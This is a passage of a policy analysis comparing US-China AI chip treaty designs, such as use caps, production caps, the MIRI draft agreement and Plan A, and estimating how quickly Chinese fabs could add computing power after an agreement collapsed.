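If Chinese plants can make 500,000 H100e a year without foreign parts, roughly what they could manage in 2026, and keep running through five years of a pure use cap, China would gain 2.5 million H100e of new chips. It could turn them to forbidden training as soon as it left the agreement. A production cap set at a tenth of that output would leave it with 250,000. Even if its plants returned to full output the day it left, they would need four and a half years to make up the difference. The real gap would probably be wider, because China would have good reason to keep building fabs under a use cap and much less under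 a production cap.

The stock wouldn't keep growing at that rate, though. Scher and colleagues point out that AI chips typically last only a few years. If they last five years, a plant with steady output only replaces old chips from the sixth year on, so extending a use cap beyond five years adds to the stock only if output rises.

Under a production cap, China's chip industry would lose some skill as well as chips, and its reserve would weaken much faster in memory than in logic. SMIC makes phone chips on the same process as the Ascend 950PR, so its engineers would stay in practice and might even improve their yields. CXMT would go on making ordinary memory but would stop stacking dies, which it does badly and most needs to practise.

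### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, published in November 2025, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Most of the draft limits how chips are used. Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These limits would stop Chinese developers from repeating the training of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

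Article V requires each country to put every cluster above 16 H100e in a declared, monitored site within 120 days, to update its register of chips every 90 days, and to give two weeks' notice before moving any. Sixteen H100s at half their rated speed would take about a week to reach the lower training threshold and two years to reach the upper one. The limit equals about 32 of Huawei's Ascend 950s or 20 of its 910Cs. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs only 60 percent as well as an H100, which would raise the 910C limit to 27. One CloudMatrix 384 system is about 19 times the limit, so nearly every useful Huawei system would be monitored.

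Article VI of the agreement provides for monitoring chips from the production of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), through testing, packaging and assembly, to installation at a declared site. It doesn't limit how many chips a country may make, but paragraph 7 allows the Executive Council to limit annual production later, so that no country builds up enough spare capacity for a rapid breakout. The limits would leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly.

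China could block such a limit because the council acts by consensus and its only initial members are the United States and China. If the two governments didn't settle a production limit at signing, Washington would need Beijing's consent later, when China had bigger fabs and more to give up. The paragraph also restricts output, although the stated concern is capacity, so SMIC could comply without giving up any machines by switching its Ascend lines to phone chips.

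The draft is much stricter about equipment. Any sale or transfer of AI chipmaking equipment needs the council's consensus, even within one country, so the United States could stop SiCarrier from selling an etching tool to SMIC. Scher and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a chip is useful for a few years, while a fab keeps producing chips for many. They are especially concerned that a country could join, build up a supply chain and then withdraw.

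However, paragraph 6 leaves equipment for other advanced chips unrestricted among the parties. SMIC uses largely the same machines for both, including the immersion scanners in China's 28nm fabs. The draft leaves the definitions to an annex, and much of the article's effect on China would depend on them.

Sales of finished AI chips between parties, by contrast, carry a presumption of approval. Taken at face value, this would let Nvidia sell to any monitored site in China. That would give Beijing a strong reason to sign, but also take customers from Huawei and fill Chinese data centres with foreign chips. The agreement could shrink China's production reserve while enlarging the stock of chips China would hold if it left.

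Paragraph 2 could turn the use cap into a production cap by accident. It halts AI chip production at any plant where inspectors can't track the output, until a technical body certifies the inspection arrangements. Each council member can veto that body's decisions. On a plain reading, Washington could keep SMIC's AI lines shut by vetoing their certification, and Beijing could do the same to an American fab.

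### Whether the supply chain is concentrated enough

Scher and colleagues consider AI chip production easy to monitor because a few companies dominate each step, but none of the companies they name is Chinese.

China's AI chip supply chain is concentrated too, because export controls force production into domestic fabs. Inspectors would have a manageable list of places to visit: SMIC, CXMT, a handful of packaging firms, and the Huawei-linked fabs if they reach volume production.

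A concentrated supply chain is also supposed to let outsiders stop production, as well as leave inspectors fewer sites to check. If China left the agreement, TSMC could stop deliveries to Chinese customers the same day, but nobody outside China could make SMIC do the same. Relying on a concentrated supply chain therefore works fairly well for China only until the agreement ends.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips is technically sufficient today, because in the worst case the parties could halt production at the few plants that matter. But their analysis leaves out sovereignty, and whether anyone could halt production at SMIC depends almost entirely on that.

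The draft's practical advice would also need to change. It suggests starting with HBM, logic dies, the later steps, and key inputs such as EUV machines, but SMIC has no EUV machines to monitor. The draft expects inspectors to recognise AI chips partly by their large HBM capacity, which the 950PR probably lacks. The 16 H100e limit would still cover the 950PR, because that limit depends on arithmetic speed. An annex written with China in mind would have to name immersion scanners, etching tools, and any memory that a packager joins to an AI logic die.

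### Plan A's monitored growth

Few treaty designers have proposed limiting chip production. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include tracking chips as they are made, but only two, one of which is the MIRI draft, include production caps.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would instead let monitored computing power grow. Chip factories would register with their government and accept inspections, buyers would need permission to resell, and software on the chips would eventually let either government halt them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The post compares this to American rules for makers of addictive medicines such as Xanax, and its guess is that chip prices would rise by a few percent. That may be right about the cost, but inspectors at a chip factory, unlike those at a Xanax factory,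 would work for a rival country that would like the factory to close.

Plan A relies on where chips are located rather than on a production cap. As Forethought describes it, China's data centres would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia, and the chips in each would lock unless they received regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other government. If China broke the agreement, Washington could stop sending the messages and destroy China's data centres. Moving the chips abroad matters because the locks are much weaker when a chip's owner has time to take the machine apart. Even so, Forethought warns that a country planning to cheat might have secretly disabled the locks, or might send troops to defend its data centres.

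A production cap wouldn't rely on Washington destroying anything, because the chips wouldn't exist.

### Checking the count at a declared fab

Any of these designs would need inspectors at Chinese plants. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they would use cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check that a plant has the capacity its owner claims and isn't making or shipping anything unauthorised. Companies would also document every time a component is transferred or stored. Under a production cap, inspectors could limit a fab to a maximum number of chips or to a list of authorised designs, two options given in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*.

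None of these sources works through the numbers. As in accounting, records from different plants have to agree, because every finished chip uses known quantities of parts. If China declares 100,000 working Ascend 950DTs in a year, and we assume the yields used earlier for SMIC and CXMT and that one package in five fails, the records should look roughly like this.

| Stage | What inspectors would count | Expected number |
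|---|---|---|
| Logic fab | Wafers printed with the Ascend pattern | 4,900 |
| Logic testing | Good dies | 250,000 |
| Memory plant | HBM wafers | 33,000 |
| Stacking | Working HBM stacks | 500,000 |
| Packaging | Packages started | 125,000 |
| Data centres | Installed chips, matched by serial number | 100,000 |

If CXMT's records showed 600,000 working memory stacks and only 500,000 were accounted for, inspectors would have to ask where the other 100,000 went, since they would be enough for 20,000 more working chips. To hide those chips, China would have to falsify the records of the logic fab, the memory plant and the packager in matching proportions.

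Yield is the weak point, because only the plant knows it. If SMIC reported that 30 percent of its dies worked when 35 percent did, it could justify about 5,800 wafers for the same declared output and keep nearly 42,000 good dies, enough for almost 17,000 working chips. CXMT would have even more room to lie, because most of its HBM fails and its yields are changing quickly. Inspectors would have to watch the tests themselves and count the rejects. Under Article V of the MIRI draft, broken chips count as working ones until officials certify their destruction. Extending that rule to rejected dies would help, especially because a government in a hurry might use dies that only partly work.

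Checking vehicles at a chip plant's gates wouldn't be enough, because chips are much easier to smuggle out than missiles. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile plants, where inspectors could weigh vehicles and x-ray some of them. But the logic dies for a thousand Ascend 950s weigh only about 1.5 kilograms, even before they are ground thinner. Inspectors would have to count the chips inside the plant, and the best place is probably the packaging line, where the parts are assembled and each chip can get a serial number. Inspectors could then escort the chips. Companies used to track sensitive chips in a similar way, with employees who watched the production run and followed the chips to their destination, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern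 For Chips*. At 100,000 chips a year, inspectors would have to follow fewer than 300 a day.

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, 2026) reviewed methods of verifying how chips are made and found that none is sufficient alone. They recommend several layers of checks, the strictest for the most critical chips, with neutral third parties to get around the industry's secrecy. Their main concern is whether anyone has tampered with a chip, which is harder to verify than how many chips a factory has shipped. But their point about secrecy applies directly to SMIC, which doesn't publish its yields even to investors.

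Rules the Trump administration introduced in January 2026 require chipmakers to have an outside laboratory confirm their chips' performance, according to Astral Codex Ten. A similar laboratory could check that a declared Ascend chip was no faster than its rating.

### Lines that make both phone and AI chips

A production cap would be hardest to verify on the SMIC lines that make both phone chips and AI chips. Both kinds go through the same machines, so inspectors couldn't determine how many AI chips a line is making from its equipment or the number of wafers.

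The patterns on a fab's photomasks reveal which chip it is making. A fab needs a set of these masks before it can make a chip, and IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* compares each mask to a custom stencil. The masks for an Ascend die are useless for a phone chip. Inspectors could register every mask set at SMIC and lock up some of the Ascend masks except during approved runs, since a fab can't finish a die if even one layer's mask is missing.

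SMIC could have a second set of masks made in secret, so inspectors would also need to check the wafers. This is easy for today's chips because a finished wafer carries about 143 Ascend 950 dies or about 459 phone chips, and the difference in the grid is visible to the naked eye. Cameras at a few points on the line, along with surprise checks of sample wafers under a microscope, would make it hard to pass off Ascend wafers as phone wafers in any significant quantity.

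China could respond by designing an AI chip out of many small dies, each about the size of a phone processor. This design would have higher packaging losses, and it would use more power because data would have to travel between more dies. But phone processors already contain circuits for AI, so inspectors might argue over whether a new die was really for a phone. Scher and colleagues say that AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips. This is true of current products, but a cap would give designers a reason to make the two harder to tell apart.

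Phone sales offer another check, but a crude one. If SMIC claimed to have made 40 million phone chips, roughly that many phones should eventually be sold. But sales figures are rarely accurate to within a million phones, and with the more favourable yields, the wafers for a million phone chips could instead provide logic for about 40,000 H100e. Huawei could also explain a shortfall in sales by saying that it was storing chips for next year's model.

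The phones themselves are a much smaller worry. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together, which nobody could arrange in secret. Plan A would not restrict consumer devices unless output were heading towards about twice its current level. Governments could then ration production permits or require chips that can't train AI.

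If a cap on chip production exempts phone chips, SMIC's lines will stay open and their workers will stay in practice, however strict the limit on AI chips. Beijing could start Ascend wafers on those lines the day after the cap collapsed, but the first chips would take about eight months.

Removing this part of the reserve would require closing the production lines altogether. *Systematically Dismantle the AI Compute Supply Chain* recommends eliminating advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. In China, closing those factories would also end Huawei's supply of domestic processors for its best phones, laptops and telecoms equipment.

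### Why each side might refuse

China has spent heavily on its chip industry so that foreigners can't cut off its supply, and a production cap would require it to give up much of that benefit and rely on an American promise. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, lists those who could obstruct an American president in carrying out Plan A, including the private owners of laboratories and data centres, Congress, the courts, and the senators who must consent to a formal treaty. Chinese negotiators can see these obstacles too. If Washington withdrew and restored its export controls, China would have neither Nvidia's chips nor a large stock of its own.

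The ratio between the two sides' production would also be a problem. If both cut production by 90 percent, Huawei would still make less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, and China would have agreed to stay that far behind. An equal limit for both sides, set at Huawei's 2026 output, would require Nvidia to cut its production by about 96 percent. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, another of Scher and colleagues' precedents, allowed Japan three-fifths of America's battleship tonnage. Japan came to resent that ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and a ratio of one to twenty-five would be harder to defend in Beijing.

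Inspections would also expose secrets. American inspectors inside SMIC would learn its yields, which tools it lacked, and who had supplied its restricted tools. Washington could use this information to tighten export controls. Neutral inspectors would reduce the problem, but the United States might not trust them.

American officials would doubt the count of China's chip production. They know that Huawei obtained dies from TSMC unnoticed, and at SMIC, management would side with Huawei. Even an accurate count at declared fabs would not cover undeclared ones.

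The United States would also give up more in the short run. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that chip production is replacing electricity as the tightest limit on how fast AI companies can expand. It also reports that five American companies plan to spend almost $700 billion this year, mostly on AI infrastructure. A production cap would hit that investment directly. Most of the capacity it would cover is in Taiwan, which couldn't easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

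A cap on chip use avoids many of these objections, which is presumably why most proposals start with one. China keeps its factories, American companies keep buying chips, and a small error in the count matters less when the monitored stock is large. But both governments let the stock grow, and each has to worry about what the other would do with its chips.

### Three compromises

A limit on HBM alone would be the easiest production cap to check. Few companies make HBM, the stacks are easy to count, and phones don't use it. The limit would also stop CXMT from improving at HBM, its weakest area, so China would begin a breakout with poor HBM yields.

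A limit on HBM would not affect the 950PR, which accounts for about three-quarters of the computing power that China could repeatedly produce by itself in 2026. Designers would switch to other kinds of memory, much as Nvidia slowed the connections between its chips to comply with the 2022 export rules. The limit would also have to cover stored HBM stacks to prevent another round of stockpiling. American companies would probably object more strongly than Chinese ones, because nearly all the best American chips need HBM.

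Another compromise is to leave production uncapped but require chips to be delivered to monitored sites. Both the MIRI draft and Plan A include this rule. Inspectors would match serial numbers at the packaging plant with chips in data centres, and China wouldn't have to close any chip plants. But inspectors would only learn where the chips are. If the cap collapsed and inspections ended, China would still have the chips, in large sites with power and cooling already connected.

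Article VII of the MIRI draft would allow inspectors to restrict the bandwidth between chips, so that a site could run existing models but not train large new ones. After a breakout, China would have to install faster links before it could train large models there. That would take some time, though Huawei is good at networking and could have stored the parts.

The other addition is locks on the chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good locks would take two to five years to develop. That estimate is for locks that can withstand covert tampering by a state that fears the consequences of being caught. A state that had openly left the agreement would not have that fear, and Huawei would have designed the Chinese chips. Locks on those chips inside China would probably delay their use by weeks or months at most.

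The remaining compromise is a freeze on new equipment for advanced fabs. Chipmaking machines are large and expensive, and inspectors could count them without learning any manufacturer's yields. A freeze would also directly limit the production reserve. Article VI already comes close to this, but it exempts equipment that makes other chips.

A freeze would take effect slowly and would not fully stop output from growing. SMIC probably already has access to enough scanners to expand, so the freeze would have to cover etching, deposition and inspection tools, which SMIC has been short of. Yields would also keep improving, which could more than double SMIC's output of good Ascend dies without any new machines. Beijing would point out that a freeze preserves TSMC's enormous lead, and might accept one only if SMIC could first grow to an agreed size.

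Monitored delivery combined with an equipment freeze looks like the most plausible bargain. The freeze would limit how fast China's output could grow, monitoring deliveries would show how many chips it had, and no working plant would have to close. HBM counts would help check the declared totals. China's stock would still rise every year, so the United States would be accepting a larger breakout later in exchange for an agreement it could verify now.

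The table shows what China would have on the day each design collapsed, assuming that it had complied until then.

| Design | AI chips | Fabs, parts and staff | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use cap with monitored delivery (MIRI draft, no production limit) | Large stock in declared sites, perhaps with slow links between chips | Running lines, many unfinished wafers, practised staff | How much China expanded its fabs during the cap |
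| Production cap (MIRI draft with annual limits) | Small stock, mostly replacements | Phone lines in practice, idle HBM lines, few unfinished AI wafers | Stored parts, and how much HBM skill is left |
| Plan A, if the United States destroys what it can reach | Those in cold storage | Little beyond older fabs | Whether China moved or defended anything first |
| Plan A, if it does not | Very large stock, if China can defeat the locks | Very large industry | Whether China can get back the chips in Canada |
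| Limit on HBM alone | Growing stock, mostly with slower memory | Running logic lines, weak HBM production | Hidden or stored HBM |
| Freeze on new equipment | Stock that grows with existing plants | Running lines with better yields but older machines | Tools moved from older fabs |
| Dismantling of AI chips and their fabs | Few or none | Older fabs, and engineers who remember the process | Whether scanners in older fabs survived |

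## How fast output could grow after a cap collapsed

On the day a cap collapsed, China could start installing any finished chips it had in storage. Chips assembled from stored dies and memory would follow, and chips from newly started wafers would come last. A simple model adds the three together:

added compute after t months = S + P + R × (t − d)

S is the computing power of the stored chips, P is what the stored parts would provide once packaged, R is the plants' monthly output, and d is the number of months before that output begins. The scarcest part sets the monthly output:

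R = h × p × min(L, M, K)

L is the number of chips a month that the supply of logic dies would allow, M is the number that the supply of memory would allow, and K is the number that packaging plants can assemble. As in the memory calculation, p is the share of packages that work, and h is the H100e rating of each chip.

For a plant that has kept running, d is zero, because wafers started before the collapse keep coming out. SMIC might have 40,000 Ascend wafers in progress, but these are the next eight months of R, so adding them to P would count them twice. P should include only surplus parts, such as dies waiting for memory. The model leaves out chips already installed in data centres.

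### From the decision to a working cluster

| Starting point | Time to finished chips |
|---|---|
| Finished chips in storage | None, though shipping takes days to weeks |
| Matching logic dies and memory in storage | About two months |
| Half-finished wafers | Two to eight months |
| New wafers on a running line | Five to eight months |
| New wafers on an idle line | Up to a year or more |
| New tools in a finished building | About a year |
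| A new fab | Several years |

JP Morgan's eight-month figure for producing an Ascend chip includes six months in the fab and two for packaging and module assembly, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. TSMC takes 90 to 100 days to process a 7nm wafer and another 30 to 60 days for advanced packaging. SMIC takes about twice as long in the fab, but China packages chips almost as quickly as Taiwan does. If SMIC matched TSMC's pace, the first new chips would arrive after four or five months. Cancelling other customers' orders would shorten the queues but wouldn't remove SMIC's extra lithography passes.

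New memory may take just as long, and Epoch AI's five-month lag for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be too short. TrendForce's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* (2024) put the time from wafer start to final packaging at more than two quarters, one and a half to two months longer than for ordinary DDR5 memory. That figure was for the world's leading memory makers, and CXMT is unlikely to be quicker.

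New plants take much longer to add output. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT began installing tools in its Shanghai memory fab in the second half of 2026 and expects volume production in 2027. That is roughly a year, not counting construction of the building. XMC's much smaller HBM line has already taken almost three years.

Finished chips still need servers, network links and power. Eric Xu of Huawei said customers had deployed more than 1,000 systems built on the Ascend 910C in a little over a year, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*. If each was a full CloudMatrix 384, they contained about 384,000 chips, or about 25,000 H100e a month. Chip supply probably limited that pace, so Chinese firms may be able to install chips faster. One or two months for installation seems a reasonable guess if the building, power and cooling are ready.

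Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable system, according to Tom's Hardware. If Nvidia's system draws about 130 kilowatts, Huawei's needs about 1.7 kilowatts per H100e. A million H100e would then require 1.7 gigawatts before counting cooling, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. Adding 42,000 H100e a month would require only about 70 megawatts of new supply a month, which looks manageable. At several hundred thousand a month, power and construction could limit growth, although newer chips may be more efficient.

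A government that chose when to leave the agreement could avoid much of the wait for new chips by starting extra wafers eight months beforehand. This would be allowed under a use cap but would violate a production cap, and inspectors at the fab would have those eight months to notice.

### Monthly output in 2026, 2028 and 2030

The table shows how long Huawei would take to add 100,000 and 1 million H100e once it was producing chips. It leaves out stored chips and parts, installation, and any growth after the collapse.

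| Year and source of memory | H100e a month | Time to 100,000 | Time to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 73,000 | 1.4 months | 14 months |
| 2026, domestic memory of all kinds | 42,000 | 2.4 months | 24 months |
| 2026, domestic HBM only | 10,000 | 10 months | More than 8 years |
| 2028, domestic HBM only | 83,000 | 1.2 months | 12 months |
| 2028, with slower memory as well | 115,000 | 0.9 months | 9 months |
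| 2030, limited by logic dies | 140,000 to 370,000 | 1 to 3 weeks | 3 to 7 months |
| 2030, Epoch AI's optimistic case | 1.0 to 1.5 million | 2 to 3 days | 3 to 4 weeks |

Reaching a million at the 2026 rate for all sources would take 14 months, but the foreign memory would run out before then. China could sustain the rate of 42,000 a month, though mostly with Ascend 950PRs.

The figure of 10,000 H100e a month with domestic HBM is an average over a year in which CXMT was only starting HBM production. If CXMT reached the 30,000 HBM wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expects at the end of 2026, the rate would rise to about 40,000 H100e a month by the following summer. But CXMT was planning only limited production at that point, so the rise will probably come later.

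The 83,000 a month comes from Epoch AI's estimate of about 1 million H100e for 2028. The next row adds slower-memory chips at the rate Huawei planned for the 950PR in 2026. Epoch AI's case for 2030 would need 80,000 to 120,000 logic wafers a month, which SMIC may not be able to make. The logic-limited row therefore assumes 30,000 wafers a month for AI chips, 50 percent more than all of SMIC's 7nm lines probably made in early 2026. It also assumes a process 20 percent denser than today's and phone-chip yields between 50 and 70 percent.

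These rates cover only Huawei. If the other Chinese designers kept a fifth of the country's computing power, national output would be a quarter higher than Huawei's alone, and each of the times would fall by a fifth.

Rated speed may also understate the performance of the chips with HBM. 聯合新聞網 reports that Chinese media compared figures published by the AI developer DeepSeek with Nvidia's own tests and found that a 950DT slightly outperformed an H200 at running models. The 950DT's rated speed is only half the H200's. The tests were separate, so the comparison is rough, and it provides little evidence about training.

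### Restarting an idle line

A production cap would leave some plants idle or working on other products. The US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, and Nvidia cancelled its orders and gave up its production slots at TSMC. The government reversed the decision in July, but by then TSMC had assigned the lines to other customers, according to TrendForce, though Nvidia's stock was thought sufficient for short-term demand. Business Day's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production* (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said restarting the supply chain would take nine months.

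Three months without orders led to a nine-month restart at TSMC, the world's best foundry, even though its machines and staff had been busy throughout. Nvidia waited partly because it had lost its place in the queue, and Beijing could avoid that delay by ordering SMIC to give Huawei its place back. But SMIC takes longer than TSMC to process wafers, so eight months from order to chip seems a fair estimate for SMIC, even if its lines were already making phone chips when the order came.

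In late 2024, Samsung switched off more than 30 percent of its 4nm, 5nm and 7nm lines at Pyeongtaek in South Korea because it lacked orders, and was considering raising that to about half, TrendForce reported. By February 2025, Samsung had lifted the shutdown and planned to run at full capacity from June, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly to Ramp up Foundry Production* (2025).

Reports conflict on when these lines recovered. In August, TrendForce's *Samsung Sees Mature Node Uptick on 4–8nm Demand Since June* (2025) put their utilisation at its highest level, after a fall below 50 percent the year before. Li and Tsai's *Samsung Foundry rebounds with utilization above 80% in 1Q26* reports that utilisation stayed below 50 percent throughout 2025 and passed 80 percent only in early 2026. The recovery therefore took either about six months or a full year. Li and Tsai blame weak orders,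 so the machines may have been ready well before demand returned.

Samsung's lines were idle for only a few months, and the company kept its engineers and the support of foreign toolmakers. A Chinese line idle for three years would keep fewer of its engineers and get less support from foreign toolmakers.

CXMT would have the hardest restart. Even experienced makers needed at least two quarters to get stable yields on eight-layer HBM3 and HBM3E, according to I-Connect007's *HBM3e 12-Hi Faces Yield Learning Curve and Customer Validation Challenges*. CXMT's wafers would take about two quarters to finish, so it would see the results of each change slowly. It would probably need at least a year before it could supply HBM steadily again.

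### Moving phone wafers to AI chips

In a small preview of a surge in demand, more Chinese companies wanted Huawei's Ascend 950DT after Washington tightened its chip rules in November 2026. 聯合新聞網 reported that some firms that had switched to Ascend within the previous two months would have to wait about a year, until the second half of 2027. Huawei evidently could not raise output quickly to meet the extra demand.

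Beijing could take stronger measures, starting with diverting wafers from phone chips. If it moved 10,000 of SMIC's wafers a month to the Ascend 950, they would add between 38,000 and 103,000 H100e a month after eight months, depending on whether phone chips yield 50 or 70 percent. The higher figure would more than triple the output China can sustain from domestic memory.

At the higher logic yield, supplying HBM for those dies would take nearly 70,000 memory wafers a month, more than twice SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026.

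Packaging could also hold back the surge. At the better yield, 10,000 wafers a month would provide dies for about 255,000 packages. Huawei's total output in 2026 implies that only about 156,000 are assembled a month, assuming one in five fails. If Chinese plants could handle no more than that, the transferred wafers would add 21,000 H100e a month instead of 103,000. The 950PR may be easier to package than chips with HBM, and China can still buy much of the equipment, so its packagers could probably expand within the eight months the wafers take, provided they started before the dies arrived.

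### Using LPDDR

LPDDR solves the memory problem for those dies. Supplying all of them would take about 30,000 ordinary memory wafers a month, less than a tenth of CXMT's expected capacity at the end of 2026. Beijing could divert this memory from phone and computer makers without waiting for new chipmaking tools.

Switching to LPDDR would do much less on its own. It raises output only if SMIC has dies to spare, and the shortage of 950PRs suggests that SMIC has few. Both LPDDR and the phone wafers are needed, because LPDDR relieves the memory shortage and the phone wafers relieve the logic shortage that follows.

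Tom's Hardware says that other Chinese chips for running models, such as Axera's AX8860P, already use LPDDR5X, but that training-class chips still need HBM. Even if some training-class chips could be made without HBM, the extra chips would share the 950PR's weakness at generating answers.

### Accepting poor yields

CXMT is already going ahead with HBM3E despite poor yields because Chinese chip designers are so short of memory, The Standard reports. Beijing could pay for more wasted wafers, but each extra 10,000 wafers a month would add only about 15,500 H100e, and CXMT would need the equipment to process them.

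Better yields would help more, and CXMT has sent customers two versions of its HBM3E, one with changes meant to improve yields. But while Beijing could order CXMT to use more wafers, an order alone wouldn't raise its yields.

A government could accept logic dies that only partly work, which might double SMIC's usable output. This could be the fastest way to increase output, because SMIC might have kept rejected dies that need only packaging and memory. It would mainly increase production of chips that use LPDDR, because HBM supply would still limit the rest.

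### Taking memory from other buyers

Beijing could also give Huawei the HBM that now goes to its rivals. If Huawei currently gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM, this would raise Huawei's output by up to a third. But China's total output would rise only if Huawei got more computing power from each stack than its rivals do.

Cambricon's plans show that there might be few chips to draw on. The company aimed to deliver about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than triple its output of the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. IDC counted only about 100,000 in the first half. Low yields at SMIC and a limited supply of high-bandwidth memory were the main risks to the plan from the start.

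Taking ordinary memory wafers from phone and computer makers is more promising in principle, since CXMT has hundreds of thousands of them. However, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* identifies the tools for making through-silicon vias as the main bottleneck in converting ordinary memory capacity to HBM. Patel and colleagues said in 2025 that CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of tools and could still buy the best via-making equipment through Japanese suppliers. They also thought it could use older bonding machines at a slower pace without much extra cost. CXMT would keep any stockpile after a collapse, but it might lose the Japanese supply within days.

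In 2024 TrendForce expected the world's supply of HBM to grow by about 260 percent in a year, to 3.6 times its previous level. The companies behind that growth had the best tools, good yields and eager customers. The wafer forecasts behind Epoch AI's model imply that the HBM available to Huawei will grow 3.4-fold between 2026 and 2027. CXMT would have to nearly match one of the industry's best years just to meet that forecast, which leaves little room for output to grow even faster.

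Combining phone wafers with LPDDR is the only one of these measures likely to add several hundred thousand H100e within a year. HBM is still the bottleneck for the better chips, and none of the quick measures would ease it much.

### The same collapse after a three-year cap

Suppose a cap begins in January 2027 and China leaves in January 2030. Under a use cap, Huawei keeps expanding. It makes about 860,000 H100e in 2027, 1.4 million in 2028, and 1.5 to 2.5 million in 2029 as it approaches the logic-limited rate for 2030. When the cap collapses, China has roughly 3.7 to 4.7 million H100e of Chinese-made chips in monitored data centres, and production continues at 140,000 to 370,000 H100e a month.

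In this scenario, a production cap limits Huawei to 50,000 H100e a year, a tenth of what it could sustain from domestic memory in 2026. SMIC keeps making phone chips but doesn't expand, because it has lost its AI customers. On the day China leaves the agreement, SMIC moves 10,000 wafers a month to AI chips with LPDDR. The first of these chips arrive eight months later, and until then Huawei's output stays at the capped rate.

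The table compares these cases for a collapse at the end of 2026. The columns for each period include only chips finished after the collapse, on the assumption that packaging keeps up.

| Case | Chinese-made chips from the cap years | Added in 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026, no surge | Not applicable | 125,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 | 1.0 million |
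| End of 2026, phone wafers and LPDDR | Not applicable | 125,000 | 250,000 | 650,000 to 910,000 | 1.6 to 2.6 million |
| January 2030, after a use cap | 3.7 to 4.7 million | 0.4 to 1.1 million | 0.8 to 2.2 million | 1.7 to 4.4 million | 3.3 to 8.9 million |
| January 2030, after a production cap | 150,000 | 13,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 to 460,000 | 0.7 to 1.7 million |

In the year after a use cap collapsed, China would add eight to ten times as much computing power as in the year after a production cap collapsed. The ratio rises to about fifteen if chips made during the cap are included. The difference in new chips narrows in the second year, because the production lines that had made phone chips are by then making AI chips every month.

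The use-cap case includes no surge because it already assumes that 30,000 logic wafers a month go to AI chips. If SMIC had other wafers to divert, output could rise further after eight months, or from the first day if Beijing had started those wafers before leaving the cap. The case also assumes that Nvidia hasn't taken Huawei's customers during the cap.

The production-cap case depends heavily on stored parts. If China had kept dies and memory for 500,000 Ascend 950DTs, it could package them over several months and get about 200,000 H100e, even if one in five failed. That would raise the six-month figure from 25,000 to 225,000 H100e. It would take 2 million HBM stacks, compared with the 13 million that China obtained before the American controls.

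Stored parts would matter much less in later months. The 200,000 H100e would raise the two-year total by 12 to 28 percent after a production cap and by at most 6 percent after a use cap.

### The assumption that moves the result most

How much China's chip industry grows before the collapse matters more than anything China does afterwards. Between 2026 and 2030, monthly output rises from 42,000 H100e to between 140,000 and 1.5 million, or three to 36 times as much. A surge after the collapse using phone wafers and LPDDR memory would multiply the two-year total by 2.6 at most. Cutting SMIC's production time from eight months to five would matter mainly in the first year, when it would give seven months of extra chips instead of four, compared with 19 instead of 16 over two years.

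That growth depends on how many wafers SMIC and CXMT can give to AI chips and how many of the dies work. Forecasters disagree about both. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make about 300,000 910Cs in 2026 with Chinese HBM, but more than 5 million if it had memory for every logic die SMIC could make. According to 3DTested, JP Morgan expected Chinese fabs to make only 800,000 to 850,000 large dies for Huawei in 2026, enough for a little over 400,000 910Cs. JP Morgan was forecasting actual production and SemiAnalysis was estimating what SMIC could make, so both figures could be right. But if JP Morgan's figure is close to SMIC's limit, China has far fewer spare wafers to redirect than the surge case assumes.

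If the cap collapsed in the next year or so, output would have little time to grow, and the result would depend more on whether chips with slower memory count. Including the 950PR, one such chip, raises the sustainable rate from 10,000 to 42,000 H100e a month and cuts the time to reach a million H100e from more than eight years to two.

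## What the added chips could train

A million H100e is about sixteen days of Nvidia's 2026 output, Epoch AI estimates. It is also almost ten times what OpenAI used for all its work at the end of 2023, the year it released GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). China's reserve therefore looks much larger than a single training run requires, even though it looks small compared with what American companies could add in the same time.

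### Against American output

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026, 23 million H100 equivalents against 880,000. Even if Huawei reached the top of Epoch's uncertainty range and Nvidia only the bottom, Huawei would produce just 6 percent as much as Nvidia. The comparison leaves out the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

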